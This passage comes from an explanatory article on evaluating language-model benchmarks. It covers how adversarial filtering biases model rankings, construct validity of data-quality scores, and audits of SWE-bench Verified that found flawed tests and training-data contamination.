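| All 1,000 questions | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Half of A's correct answers dropped | 67% | 80% | 71% |
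| All of A's correct answers dropped | 0% | 80% | 25% |

A worse model can even score higher than a better one. If B had answered only 75% of the original questions correctly, with independent errors, it would still score eight points higher than A on the set of 600.

Phang and colleagues found this kind of distortion in practice. They fully trained 18 models and ranked them on the complete validation sets, then again on versions that AFLite had filtered using each model's embeddings. Almost every model fell in the ranking on the version filtered with its own embeddings, often by several places. None rose, and the only models that didn't fall were the weakest, which could not fall any further.

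The other models also changed rank, especially on the NLI datasets. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI validation set, but none exceeded 45% after the strongest model was used to filter it. If 18 models score between 35% and 45%, the average gap between adjacent scores is about 0.6 points. On a test of 1,000 examples, each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so much of the ranking would be due to chance. As Phang and colleagues point out, we should therefore expect some reshuffling even if the filter isn't biased against particular models.

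Adversarial examples written by people showed a similar pattern. RoBERTa scored clearly below chance on the two rounds of Adversarial NLI in which writers had tried to fool it, while most other models scored at about chance. This evidence is weaker because it covers few datasets and target models.

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, consider examples that current models fail on neither necessary nor sufficient for a good benchmark. A new model can top an adversarial leaderboard by making different mistakes instead of fewer, since the filter has removed many of the questions that would expose its own mistakes. A developer could even aim for this, for example by avoiding the data that the filter model learned from. Filtering also removes whole skills that the filter model has already mastered, although a competent system needs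 them. Bowman and Dahl instead propose four requirements:

- A benchmark should test the full range of language that the task involves, with so few artifacts that a model can't do well without the intended skills.
- Its labels should be correct, and it should handle real disagreement between annotators properly.
- It should be large or difficult enough to detect differences that matter.
- It should reveal harmful social biases and not favor models that have them.

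Meeting the size requirement is expensive. Going from 98% to 98.1% accuracy removes the same share of errors as going from 80% to 81%, but the difference is a tenth as large. Bowman and Dahl estimate that detecting the smaller difference takes about a hundred times as many examples. The standard formula for comparing two accuracies gives a factor closer to 12, because scores near 100% vary less by chance. Even with that factor, if detecting the larger difference took 2,000 examples, detecting the smaller one would take over 20,000. Bowman and Dahl put the cost of 500,000 NLI examples with ten labels each at more than $1 million.

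### The reply from defenders of adversarial tests

The strongest argument for filtering is that a test can't usefully rank models if they all get nearly everything right. Bowman and Dahl agree with supporters of filtering that existing benchmarks are saturated and contain artifacts, and disagree only about the remedy. Phang and colleagues' results partly support filtering. Filtering with stronger models made the tests harder for almost all models, and on two question-answering datasets the better models still tended to rank higher. Examples that people label differently could also be useful if a test compared a model's predictions with the full range of human answers instead of a single label.

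Builders can also exclude the models used for filtering from the comparison. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) did this for questions about facts, keeping only those that five open-weight models all failed to answer, then testing proprietary models. This removes the most direct bias, but it can't guarantee a fair comparison, because some proprietary models may share more errors with the five than others do.

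*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, checks for such bias. It kept harmful questions that at least two of five model families refused to answer. Because refusing is the right response, this filter could favor those families. The paper therefore compares 15 models from these families with three general-purpose models that played no part in the filtering. This check takes little effort, but three models are a small control group, and they might be less safe for other reasons.

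Another approach is to have many models challenge each other. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) rated eight language models both on solving mathematical problems and on writing problems that are difficult but solvable, with people as the final judges. The paper reports stable scores that correlate with other measures of ability. Because no single model determines which problems count, this approach avoids the main flaw in the case of A and B.

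For software tasks, *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) recommends filtered benchmarks for comparing models and minimally filtered ones for testing robustness. This makes sense if people filtered the benchmark by removing faulty problems, but removing whatever one model can solve distorts the comparison. Reporting scores on both the full and the filtered set is a simple precaution, since a change in the ranking would be a reason to look for bias.

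### When the score becomes the target

Selecting examples by score causes some distortion even if nobody tries to game the score. Suppose a score is the sum of an example's real quality and an irrelevant feature, which vary independently and by the same amount. Among examples with very high scores, on average only half of the amount above the average score comes from quality. Writers and text generators can make this worse, because the irrelevant feature is often easier to change than quality.

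Direct evidence supports some of this. AutoFix raised the treat example's score but left both clues to the label in place. Removing known clues left other clues in place or created new ones in WANLI, in GoldenSwag and after z-filtering.

Edits can also change properties that nobody is monitoring. *Measuring Adversarial Datasets* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2023) compared texts before and after editing in two datasets. One contains film reviews that crowdworkers minimally edited to reverse the opinion, and the other contains passages rewritten to contradict what a language model had produced from memory. Coherence, which the makers of both datasets had meant to preserve, hardly changed. But more than half of the film reviews became less fluent, as measured by perplexity, and the contradictory passages changed significantly on every measure. The edits did not always make the text harder either,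 since average PVI rose slightly for the reviews. The editors were not trying to raise a score, so the study shows only how easily other properties change.

The claim that quality scores push writers toward unnatural language is plausible but still mostly untested. Several DQI terms favor new words and little overlap with the premise, and AutoFix did produce the phrase "organizing to rest on a treadmill". But a few odd sentences from a rewriting tool don't show what people would write. Someone could test the claim by asking readers to rate the naturalness of sentences written with and without feedback, and not telling them which are which.

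Rewarding a measured feature can improve a dataset. Bowman and Dahl cite OCNLI, a Chinese NLI dataset whose writers earned bonuses for examples that avoided overused words and constructions. They report that the bonuses significantly improved the data on a small scale and left writers largely free to be creative. A bonus for avoiding specific words may also be harder to game than seven colored circles.

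### Evidence that a score measures what it should

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the thing it is named after. Psychologists developed the idea for traits they can't observe directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) applied it to 445 language-model benchmarks with the help of 29 expert reviewers. Only 53.4% of the benchmark papers gave evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. In 27.0%, the builders chose at least some questions because they were readily available.

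Bean and colleagues examined whole benchmarks, but the same standards can apply to scores for single examples. An artifact score would have convergent validity if it agreed with other measures of artifacts, discriminant validity if it did not mainly reflect something else, and content validity if it covered all the important kinds of artifact. The tests below would provide much of the evidence for validity.

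| Evidence | Possible test | Result that would count against the score |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with experts | Experts separately judge artifacts, label validity and naturalness, without seeing the scores | It agrees with wrong labels as closely as with artifacts |
| Stability across dataset sizes | Score random samples of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples from one dataset | It changes systematically with sample size |
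| Stability across models | Recalculate it with different similarity or reference models | The same examples get very different ranks |
| Out-of-distribution prediction | Train on high-scoring examples and on random ones, with equal size and label mix | Both models do equally well on new data |

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) give a useful example of how to measure expert agreement in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, although they looked for faulty questions instead of artifacts. If all questions in a benchmark measure one ability, models that answer one question correctly should also tend to do better on the others. They flagged questions that broke this pattern and had experts review 50 from each of nine benchmarks. On the benchmark where this worked best, 84% of the flagged questions had real faults. Precision rose with the number and variety of models, and they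 recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organizations.

Truong and colleagues' results also show that expert agreement depends on what the experts look for. An earlier review of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had marked 88 of 997 questions as ambiguous or wrongly answered. When Truong and colleagues also counted grading faults, such as accepting "$7" but not "$7.00", they found about 30 of the first 100 questions invalid. Such faults can greatly change a model's rank. DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place after researchers revised GSM8K.

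Several of the scores are unstable. Many DQI components change with the size of the dataset, and PVI scores from different models agreed only moderately on CoLA. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes a similar problem with scoring whole models, where standard statistical methods for extracting abilities from benchmark results often produce a number that mainly reflects model size. Kearns accounts for size separately, and the resulting estimates more accurately predict results on benchmarks left out of the analysis. DQI would need a similar correction for dataset size.

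Out-of-distribution prediction is the hardest test to pass by accident, but a selection could still improve a model's results by correcting the label mix or removing wrong labels, without removing any artifacts. The evaluation therefore needs several unrelated test sets, a random control, and a separate check that the label has become harder to guess from part of the input. WANLI met some of these conditions, and the published tests of DQI met fewer.

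### Faults outside the text: SWE-bench Verified

Even a perfect measure of an example's text would miss some faults. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real issues from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives an issue's description and the code from before the fix, and its solution counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that 93 software developers helped select the issues, and that three of them checked each one. Epoch AI had still estimated an error rate of 5% to 10%, and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

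OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%, or 82 problems:

- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests demanded one particular implementation and rejected other correct ones. One test looked for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentions.
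- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description did not ask for. One description covered a single issue, while its tests covered three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only problems that a strong model often failed. But the 82 faulty problems alone make up 16% of the 500, more than Epoch AI had estimated. If no model could solve them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

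Some models solved problems that should have been nearly impossible, including GPT-5.2, which solved 31. In one case, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description didn't call for, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had added it. When OpenAI probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Their training data evidently included at least part of the benchmark.

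Counting words or phrases in the descriptions could not reveal these faults. Difficulty scores would respond to them but might mislead, because a problem looks harder when a test rejects correct solutions and easier when models have memorized the solution. If the solution were in the training data of only the newest and strongest models, item response theory would even give a faulty problem high discrimination, which is normally the sign of a good one. OpenAI needed repeated rounds of expert review to find the faults.

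The hidden tests reject some correct solutions, but they can also be too lenient. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, had project maintainers review solutions to 95 of the 500 issues. The maintainers would reject many of the solutions that pass the tests.

Exposure to a benchmark during training does not necessarily change which model ranks highest. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) found that exposure gave a particular model an advantage in only 3 of 188 model-benchmark pairs. The method can't detect exposure that affects all models equally, and it probably misses some cases among reasoning models. Rankings may therefore be more trustworthy than scores, especially if all the competing models were exposed to some of the answers, as were the three models OpenAI probed.
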